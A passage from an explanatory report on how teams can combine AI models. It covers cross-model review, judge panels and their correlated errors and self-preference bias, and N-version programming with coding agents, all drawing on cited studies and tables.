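The team can then drop models that are much weaker than the best one, with a cutoff that depends on the method. In a three-way vote, partners for a model with 90% accuracy need at least 75% accuracy, as worked out earlier. For a judge, the cutoff comes from the table of joint results. If only the best model is right on 230 tasks and only the partner is right on 30, the judge has to be right on more than 88% of these disagreements to beat the best model alone, which few teams can count on. With reliable automatic tests, the team can keep a weak model if it is cheap enough.

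The team should measure how often the remaining models fail together and, above all, how many of the best model's errors each candidate avoids. If there are too many candidates to test, the compression method can produce a shortlist. If no candidate avoids more than a few of those errors, the team can keep the best model alone.

Otherwise it should add the most promising candidate, run the complete system on the tasks used for choosing, and repeat only while the result improves. Testing every set is risky because eleven models can form 165 trios, and part of the top scorer's lead will probably be due to luck. The final check therefore needs tasks that played no part in the choice.

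In that check, the team should count how many of the best model's errors the combined system fixed and how many of its right answers the system broke. Suppose it fixed 40 and broke 20 in 1,000 tasks, a gain of two percentage points. If the two systems were equally good, a split this uneven would happen in about one in a hundred such checks. With 100 tasks, the same rates would mean 4 fixed and 2 broken, which could easily be chance. With so few tasks, the team should collect more before adding the model, or stay with the best single member.

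## Having a different model check the work

Unlike a voter, a reviewer can block faulty work by itself, but it can also block good work. It therefore has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong work it approves, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct work it rejects. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so it can be misleading. If a writer is right 90% of the time, a reviewer that approves everything is also right 90% of the time, even though it catches no errors.

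The value of an approval also depends on how often the writer is right. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line and test their own solutions. On average, the agents detected 61% of their wrong first solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. Yet only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct, because roughly seven in ten first solutions were wrong. If the writer were right 90% of the time, about 95% of approved work would be correct at the same detection and pass rates.

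To see how much shared blind spots matter, suppose a writer gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong. The reviewer misses every error in the blind spots the two models share, catches 80% of the writer's other errors, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 correct tasks (5%). The writer then revises every flagged task, which fixes half of the errors caught but spoils a third of the correct tasks flagged. Fixing half is realistic, since the agents in Luo's study repaired 49% of the errors they detected. The one-third figure is only an assumption.

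| Writer's errors in shared blind spots | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Change in correct tasks after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of 100 | 64 | 36 | 45 | +17 |
| 40 of 100 | 48 | 52 | 45 | +9 |
| 60 of 100 | 32 | 68 | 45 | +1 |
| 80 of 100 | 16 | 84 | 45 | −7 |

In the earlier 1,000-task example, model B fails on 60 of A's 100 errors. If B can't recognise an error on a task it would get wrong itself, having B review A's work gains almost nothing. B may do better, because it would give a different wrong answer on 15 of the 60, and because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. The loss in the bottom row is also realistic, since Codex broke more of Claude's programs than it repaired when reviewing them.

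If a person reviews each objection before anything changes, false alarms take time but don't spoil correct work. If 60 errors are in the models' shared blind spots, that person would review 77 tasks to find 32 errors.

### Checking within and across families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) ran 37 openly available models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. Their main comparison of verifiers used 21 of the models, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each verifier read a question and an answer, reasoned about them, and judged whether the answer was correct.

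The researchers measured the benefit as verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the writer's answers. In the second row of the table above, the verifier accepts 855 correct tasks and 52 wrong ones, so accepted work is 94.3% correct and the gain is 4.3 percentage points. A system could approach that gain by asking for new answers until the verifier accepts one. The gain is an upper limit because it assumes that the writer will eventually get every question right if it keeps trying.

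| Who checks the answer | Average gain | Wrong answers accepted by more able verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model that wrote it | Smallest | More |
| Another model from the same family | Slightly larger | More |
| A model from another family | Largest | Slightly fewer |

The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. One likely reason is that they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the two older families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the writer's.

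Gains were larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check even if it took a long time to fill in, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

The order in the table partly reflects differences in the models' ability. When a strong model checks itself, it is checking a strong model's work, but its average for other families includes work by much weaker models, whose errors are more numerous and perhaps easier to spot. The family labels are also imperfect. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on answers from its own larger model, so the models in some "cross-family" pairs are related.

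### Accepting one's own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated ability from difference more carefully. It tested six small, openly available models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own work, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers on average. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written each one, for a total of 122,364 judgements. The analysis accounted for some verifiers approving more answers overall and some models making more convincing errors.

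All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that approves 60% of other models' errors would approve about 78% to 93% of its own.

Some of this is a general preference models have for their own answers, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. The difference ranged from 26 points stronger for one model to 7 points weaker for another.

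This is good evidence that a different model can help for reasons other than ability, at least among small models looking at medical images. However, *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), which covers turning written laboratory procedures into robot instructions, reports that pairing different models helped only if the checking model was good at finding faults.

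### Song's review experiment

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested something close to the software team's choice. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, for a total of 150. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the work in 900 sessions under ten set-ups, and a program matched their comments to the planted errors.

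| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- |
| Claude twice, in new conversations | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, without one piece whose review failed | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once, without the same piece | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Claude reviews. Its lead over two GPT reviews was only 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10, so it could be due to chance. A single GPT review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so the mixed pair may have beaten the Claude pair only because GPT was the better reviewer.

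Because Claude wrote all the work, the experiment can't show whether GPT's reviews scored higher because GPT is a different model or because it is a better reviewer. A better test would also have both models review work written by GPT. If GPT is just the better reviewer, it should score higher there too, but if difference matters, Claude should do relatively better. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude's, which suggests that difference alone isn't enough.

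Claude and GPT found partly different errors. Together they found 85, including 35 that both found. If their findings had been statistically independent, the total would have been about 96. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The best reviewer also depended on the material. On a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of comments that were correct, Claude led GPT on code by 40.7% to 37.2%, while GPT led on tutorials by 42.1% to 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Outside reviewers also raised distinctive false alarms, such as claiming that a tool mentioned in the work did not exist, probably because they had not learned about it in training.

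Song, the sole author, discloses serious problems with the data. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its comments appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Nobody checked the matching program by hand, and it can credit a comment just for pointing to the right line. It also compares keywords with Korean text. In one run, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings.

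Results also varied widely between runs. Claude found 56 planted errors in one run, 37 in another and 29 in a third, and the headline comparison uses one of the better combinations. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, the mixed pair led by only 0.5 points, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The 14-point gain is a good reason for a team to run such a test on its own work, but it is a poor estimate of how much the team would gain.

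### Disagreement as a warning

Comparing two models' answers can also expose errors, without an answer key and without either model judging the other's work. A's and B's answers differ on 115 of the 1,000 tasks, including the 55 where A makes an error that B doesn't repeat.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper version in which the second model only reads the answer. For each token, the system records the probability p that the second model gave it, and then calculates

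cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

If the second model assigns an answer's two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is about 1.2. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, the score is 10, which means the answer was unlikely according to the second model. The method can flag an error the first model made with complete confidence. But it requires access to token probabilities, which not every developer provides, and it may penalise a correct answer for unusual wording.

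On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. This worked even when the second model wasn't much more accurate than the first. On trivia questions, a more accurate second model helped, presumably because it had learned facts that the first hadn't.

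The warning fails when both models lack the same knowledge. When a Qwen model read trivia answers from a Mistral model of almost equal accuracy, the figure was 42%, worse than guessing, while using Mistral's own uncertainty gave 85%. On school math problems, cross-model perplexity reached only 62%, but having the second model solve each problem and comparing the answers reached 90%. For calculations, a full second answer is probably worth the extra computation. Gorbett and Jana didn't test second models weaker than the first.

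### The same model with new evidence

A team can also make a reviewer differ from the writer by giving it different information. The simplest way is to start a new conversation, but this may not do much. In Song's data, Claude's combined score rose only from 27.1% to 28.6% with a new conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. When the medical models answered a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it.

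Asking the model a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the same model answer again, then turn any disagreement between its two answers into a specific question about the image. In a new session, the model answered only that question, without seeing either earlier answer. A last step decided which of the two earlier answers the new one supported. This reduced false acceptances from just over 70% to 40%, but the published averages imply that false alarms on correct answers rose from about 16% to 38%.

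A verifier with tools and source documents can find evidence that the writer overlooked. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long office and coding tasks, using the same model as writer and verifier. The model made ten attempts at each task. In one session, it then investigated claims on which the attempts differed, and in another it looked for evidence against claims on which they all agreed. In both sessions, it could open the source files and redo calculations. In a third session, it used the findings to choose and revise one attempt.

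| Method | Average score, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average score, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Merging ten attempts without checking evidence | 49.9 | 52.3 |
| Checking and revising with files and tools, without special instructions | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Files and tools alone added less than a point to what merging achieved. Most of the further gain came from telling the model what to look for and how to divide the work. Tools were also not enough for the agents in Luo's study, which could run any test they liked and still missed 39% of their errors. Self-checking still helped them, and their accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between their first and final solutions.

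Agreement among the attempts was a poor guide to correctness. On one benchmark, 34% of the claims that all ten Claude attempts shared were wrong. Where the attempts differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. The session that challenged shared claims also missed many errors. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step. A different model might have checked other steps, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try one.

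### What to try first

A team should first check the work against evidence such as tests and source documents, which can expose errors that both models would miss by reading alone. It can then have the same model review the work in a new conversation, using specific questions such as whether a total matches the invoices, because a model asked only "Is this correct?" may solve the whole problem again and repeat its mistake.

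Next the team should measure how many errors still get through, using work with known errors. It also needs work known to be correct, to measure false alarms. As in a joint test, about a hundred errors are enough for a rough estimate.

If too many errors remain, the team can compare adding two reviews by the model that wrote the work, two by the outside model, or one by each. If two reviews by the outside model work as well as the mixed pair, that model may simply be more capable, and the team should try it as the writer too. If the mixed pair works best, the outside model is worth considering as a reviewer, but it should only comment until the team knows how often its objections are right.

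A team with no labelled work can use disagreement between the models to decide what a person should read. That person should also read a random sample of the work on which the models agree, since the models won't disagree when they make the same error.

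## Panels of AI judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade the output of other models, because human grading is slow and expensive. The judge may score a single answer, check it against a reference answer or pick the better of two. A reviewer's verdict affects one piece of work, but developers usually combine a judge's verdicts into a ranking of models or a set of preferred answers for training. Consistent bias therefore matters more than occasional error. If a judge is biased toward long answers, wordy models will rise in the ranking no matter how many answers it grades.

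A judge panel is a group of models that grade the same output separately. The system then averages their scores or takes a majority vote. If each judge favours its own developer's models, a panel drawn from several developers should cancel much of that bias, but it can't cancel a preference that all the judges share.

### Three small judges instead of one large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a varied panel of small ones. The panel consisted of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Command R, from the researchers' own company, Cohere. They compared it with GPT-4, then the usual judge. On three question-answering datasets, the judges decided whether a model's answer matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human graders as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and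 1 for perfect agreement. The last column compares each judge's ranking of chatbots with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers.

| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Chatbot Arena (correlation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.817 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
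| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every comparison and cost seven to eight times less. When it estimated different models' accuracy, its errors relative to the human figures also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

However, GPT-4 was a weak baseline. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was overcomplicating a simple matching task, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's, and slightly lower on HotpotQA. The panel had a larger lead in ranking chatbots, but that test covered only a few models.

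### Nine judges against the best one

Kohli mainly compared a panel of AI judges with the best single judge. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets has labels from 100 people, and the most common label counts as correct. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two replies. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of the four datasets.

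| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Kohli made the predictions for the three language datasets by sorting items into three bands according to how much people disagreed about them. Kohli then simulated the votes in each band, keeping each judge's real pattern of mistakes but drawing its votes independently of the other judges' votes. The real panel fell 8 to 22 points short of these predictions. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if they voted independently.

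Mixing model families did little to prevent this. On MNLI, the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude and Gemini. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, while asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

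Kohli also tried alternatives to a plain majority vote. One gave more weight to accurate judges, and another, the Dawid–Skene method, estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without an answer key. These closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges. A third, which weighted judges by how their errors correlated, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

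### How well the result holds up

Kohli identified the best judge using the same answer key used to score the panel, which a team without labels can't do. A team that chose Claude because it was the best judge on SNLI and RewardBench would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the panel and 67.5% for the average judge. A panel can therefore be a sensible choice for a team that doesn't know which judge to trust.

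The language datasets also contain many items on which people disagree. For example, some people would say that "A man plays a guitar on a stage" implies "A man performs for an audience", and others would say that it neither implies it nor rules it out. On the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote among annotators, it had about two.

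People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, nine would provide about 3.9 to 5.5, so a fair target for nine AI judges is four or five effective votes. For the estimate, Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's 100. Since the draws are independent, all of the correlation comes from some items being more divisive than others. Real annotators might also share biases that this method misses.

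The 22-point shortfall on MNLI is therefore a poor guide to how much a better panel could gain. It is measured against the independent prediction, which treats all items in a band as equally hard for a given judge, but some items may be worded in a way that misleads every model. The shortfall shows that the errors overlap, but the dispute over difficulty also applies here, and three bands are too few to settle it.

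Newer models have not changed the main finding. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three language datasets. The judges came from ten developers and included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective votes of all 32 judges | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Accuracy of all 32 judges | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
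| Best judge's accuracy | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy of the five best judges voting together | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |

The full panel beat the best judge only on SNLI, but a vote among the five most accurate judges beat it on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. So Kohli's finding of about two effective votes holds up well. The finding that a panel can't meaningfully beat its best judge applies to panels that include weaker judges, and a small panel of strong judges may slightly outperform its best member.

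Li and colleagues also compared how the judges' votes split with how the 100 people's labels split. The 32 judges came about as close to the human split as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding any number of similar judges would have raised these figures by less than 0.3.

Replacing some judges worked better than adding more. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two with less accurate judges whose errors were more distinctive. The best swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Part of that gain is probably luck, because the researchers searched thousands of panels and scored them on the same items they used for the search.

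### Allowing for correlation between judges

Suppose two judges, each 80% accurate, call an answer good, and a third, 85% accurate, calls it bad. If their errors are independent and good and bad answers are equally common, the odds are 2.8 to 1 that the answer is good. But if the first two judges always agree, their votes count as one, and the odds are 1.4 to 1 that the answer is bad.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a method that estimates the correlation between each pair of judges. If two judges are equally correlated on good and bad answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the correlation. If they agree more on bad answers than on good ones, their agreement is itself evidence about the answer's quality, so the rule has to consider pairs of votes.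 The paper also proves that in some cases a method that assumes independence keeps making errors however many judges vote, while one that models the correlation approaches perfect accuracy as judges are added. In tests with six judges on relevance, toxicity and summaries, the new method beat older methods.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden factors that influence many judges at once. Their method uses correlations among scores to separate these factors. It treats the strongest as the quality of the answer and the others as shared biases, then reweights the judges. On a dataset of paper reviews, one of the supposed biases rose with review length.

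With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE reduced the average scoring error on one dataset by 26.8% compared with a majority vote, and by about 9% compared with averaging the scores. At least one of CARE's two versions beat all the older methods on five of six datasets that required a choice between two options. But on one of the six, a test of which reply people preferred, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while a majority vote scored 62.6%. A team would need some human labels to choose between the versions and to check that the strongest factor really is quality. If length has the most influence on all the judges' scores, CARE could treat length as quality.

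Kohli doubts that methods like CARE can overcome the lack of independent votes, but didn't test any. Kohli's results are compatible with CARE's, because reweighting can reduce a bias that affects some judges more than others. When every judge makes the same mistake, the votes contain no information that reweighting could use to correct it.

### Bias towards similar models

Kim and colleagues studied AI judges that use their own answers as the answer key. In the earlier 1,000-task example, models A and B give the same answer on 885 tasks, including 45 where they make the same mistake. If A is the judge, B scores 88.5%, slightly above its true accuracy of 88%. If B is the judge, A also scores 88.5%, below its true accuracy of 90%, because B marks A wrong on every task that A gets right and B gets wrong.

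The same pattern appeared on the Helm leaderboard, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. A weak judge can therefore hide a better model's progress. The effect may be smaller when a judge sees the reasoning behind an answer, because it may then detect a mistake that it would have made itself.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges read free-text answers from 39 models and mark them right or wrong without an answer key. The models had also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The largest Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

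All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it was generally higher for small judges. The bias extended beyond a judge's own model family, so choosing a judge from another developer may not remove it.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias is easy to mismeasure. The researchers had judges from four openly available model families compare answers from those same families. Largely because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse, the Qwen judge seemed to favour its own family's answers by 16 points and the Yi judge seemed unbiased. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, the advantage from having a judge from that family was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi,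 and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

Familiarity may partly explain why judges prefer text from their own family. This text was easier for judges to predict, and controlling for that reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The experiment can't show that predictability causes the preference, since something else might make related text both easier to predict and more appealing.

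The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice of winner in 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

### Running a panel

A team should have people grade a sample of the output before relying on an AI panel. For example, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for ten models' work on 300 patient records, too many for its medical experts to provide. Three models from different developers did the scoring instead, and the researchers calibrated them on 300 scores from an expert panel. The models agreed fairly well with the experts but were consistently stricter, a bias that calibration can correct.

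One correction for the whole panel is enough only if the judges are equally strict with every model. Judges overrate some models and underrate others, so Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against human labels. The human-labelled sample should therefore include work from every model in the comparison.

Judges should come from outside the model families they are grading. If that isn't possible, no family in the comparison should dominate the panel. The team should also measure how similar each judge's errors are to those of the models it grades, since models from different developers can still be alike. Judges that compare two answers should see each pair in both orders.

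Unanimous verdicts also need checking. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries that accept a generated database query only if every judge approves it. This rule is cautious, but it gives less protection than it would if the judges were independent. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. When Kohli's judges disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

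Disagreement among the judges still exposed most of the panel's errors. The judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, including about 251 of the 280 that the panel got wrong. The other 29 errors were among the 319 unanimous verdicts.

Before adding another judge, a team should calculate how many effective votes that judge would contribute. On MNLI, an average pair of Kohli's judges provided 1.45 effective votes, three provided 1.69, five 1.96 and all nine 2.18. Effective votes don't determine accuracy, so the team should also check whether the larger panel agrees better with the team's human labels. Once neither figure improves noticeably, the money is better spent on more human labels, which can reveal mistakes that the whole panel shares.

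## Running several independently written programs

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. Separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and acts on the majority's result. If only one version has a particular bug, the vote overrides its wrong output.

Two versions of a program are enough for a system that has a safe state to fall back on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their results diverged. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs produced different results.

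### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Engineers were already calculating the reliability of such systems as if versions failed independently. To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 output values with those of a carefully checked reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

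Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, against a threshold of 2.33. Each shared fault they examined appeared in programs written by students from both universities.

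Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle they form can be either 0 or 180 degrees. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of the cases where the second did.

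The task may have made joint failures more common. Many of the conditions ask whether at least one set of points has some property. If a program misjudges one set, the answer is still right whenever another set has the property, so mistakes show only on inputs where few sets have it. Even programs with unrelated mistakes will therefore tend to fail on the same inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this error masking and suggests that the launch task could be close to a worst case for it.

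### The dispute, and Hatton's reply

Avizienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process. They conjectured that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argued that a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, whether or not they contain the same fault. Their critics had published no test of whether such failures were independent. A NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which one of the critics had helped to run, did test this and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson also argued that the critics' latest experiment left little room for diversity, because its 64-page specification, compared with six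 pages in their own experiment, prescribed algorithms as well as results.

They were right about independence, but the critics' objections about process had some merit. Bishop reports that a later experiment, which used a stricter procedure for answering the teams' questions and much heavier testing, ended with 11 of 12 versions free of known faults.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, asked whether several ordinary versions are better than one excellent version even if their failures are correlated. He concluded that they are, and that they are worth the money in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

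Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, analysed the Knight–Leveson data. The average program failed on 698 of the million inputs and the average group of three on 37, a 19-fold improvement. But one very poor program accounted for about half of all the single-program failures. Without it the improvement was 11-fold, still a large gain for programs whose failures were correlated.

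Hatton also expected voting to help more as the versions improved. The Knight–Leveson data broadly fit this expectation, but the NASA data show the opposite. Voting cut failures only 2.1-fold in the operating condition where the NASA programs were most reliable, compared with 64-fold and 12-fold in the two conditions where they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues therefore doubted that anyone could assume in advance that diversity would be worthwhile.

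The money for three programs might have been better spent on one, even with an 11-fold improvement over an average program. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) recounts the computer scientist Lui Sha's comparison between spending a fixed budget on three voting versions and spending it all on one. Sha almost always preferred the single version.

### The same task with coding agents

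With coding agents, producing another version now takes only a prompt and some computing time. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

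| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures, single program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures, group of three | 37 | 131 |
| Single program, leaving out the worst | 354 | 173 |
| Group of three, leaving out the worst | 32 | about 123 (estimate) |

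The agents' programs failed less often than the students' when run individually, but more often when run in voting groups of three. This comparison calls for some caution because the two sets of programs were tested on different inputs. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reran several of the agents' programs with radar points bunched together instead of spread evenly, and their failure rate rose by up to 3.9 times. Even so, voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students'.

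Counting joint failures is a misleading way to compare the agents with the students, because an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. The agents look better on this measure, with 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected if programs failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. The published totals almost exactly fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs.

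### One mistake in eighteen programs

Most of the failures came from the ninth and fourteenth conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right way to check is to find the smallest circle that encloses all three. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

The smallest circle that encloses a triangle also passes through all three corners if the triangle has no obtuse angle, but for a long, flat triangle the circle through the corners is much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred halfway along the long side, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, a correct program reports that the points fit, while a faulty one that uses the larger circle reports that they don't.

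Changing the programming language doesn't prevent this mistake, because the same wrong geometric formula can be written in Rust or Pascal. Changing the developer doesn't prevent it either if several developers' models have learned the same shortcut. Both kinds of variety did help a little. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%). Pairs in the same language matched exactly in 63% of cases, compared with 55% for pairs in different languages.

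Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but hardness and ambiguity call for different remedies. The circle conditions are hard but not ambiguous. They concern points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, and using the circumcircle to test this is wrong. Two other conditions, about angles, are ambiguous. The specification lets programmers measure an angle in either direction but requires them to compare numbers to only six significant digits. At that precision, the two directions can give different answers in borderline cases. Clearer wording would fix the angle conditions, but for the circle conditions the specification would have to warn explicitly against using the circumcircle.

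### What the vote fixed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. They call this strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the gain from voting comes from outvoting one program. The worst version failed on 10,469 inputs, 56% of all the single-program failures. It made the circle mistake too, but the other programs almost never failed on about 10,000 of those inputs, so any two of them would outvote it. Without that program, single versions average 173 failures. If 17 of the remaining 47 share the circle mistake, groups of three average about 123. Voting then removes about 30% of failures instead of two thirds.

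Voting can't correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs in a group make it. This happens in 5,406 groups, or 31%, compared with 38% of single programs that make the mistake. Those groups account for nearly all the remaining failures, though none failed more than 419 times. Larger groups would lower the share only slowly, since a majority would still make the mistake in 27% of groups of five.

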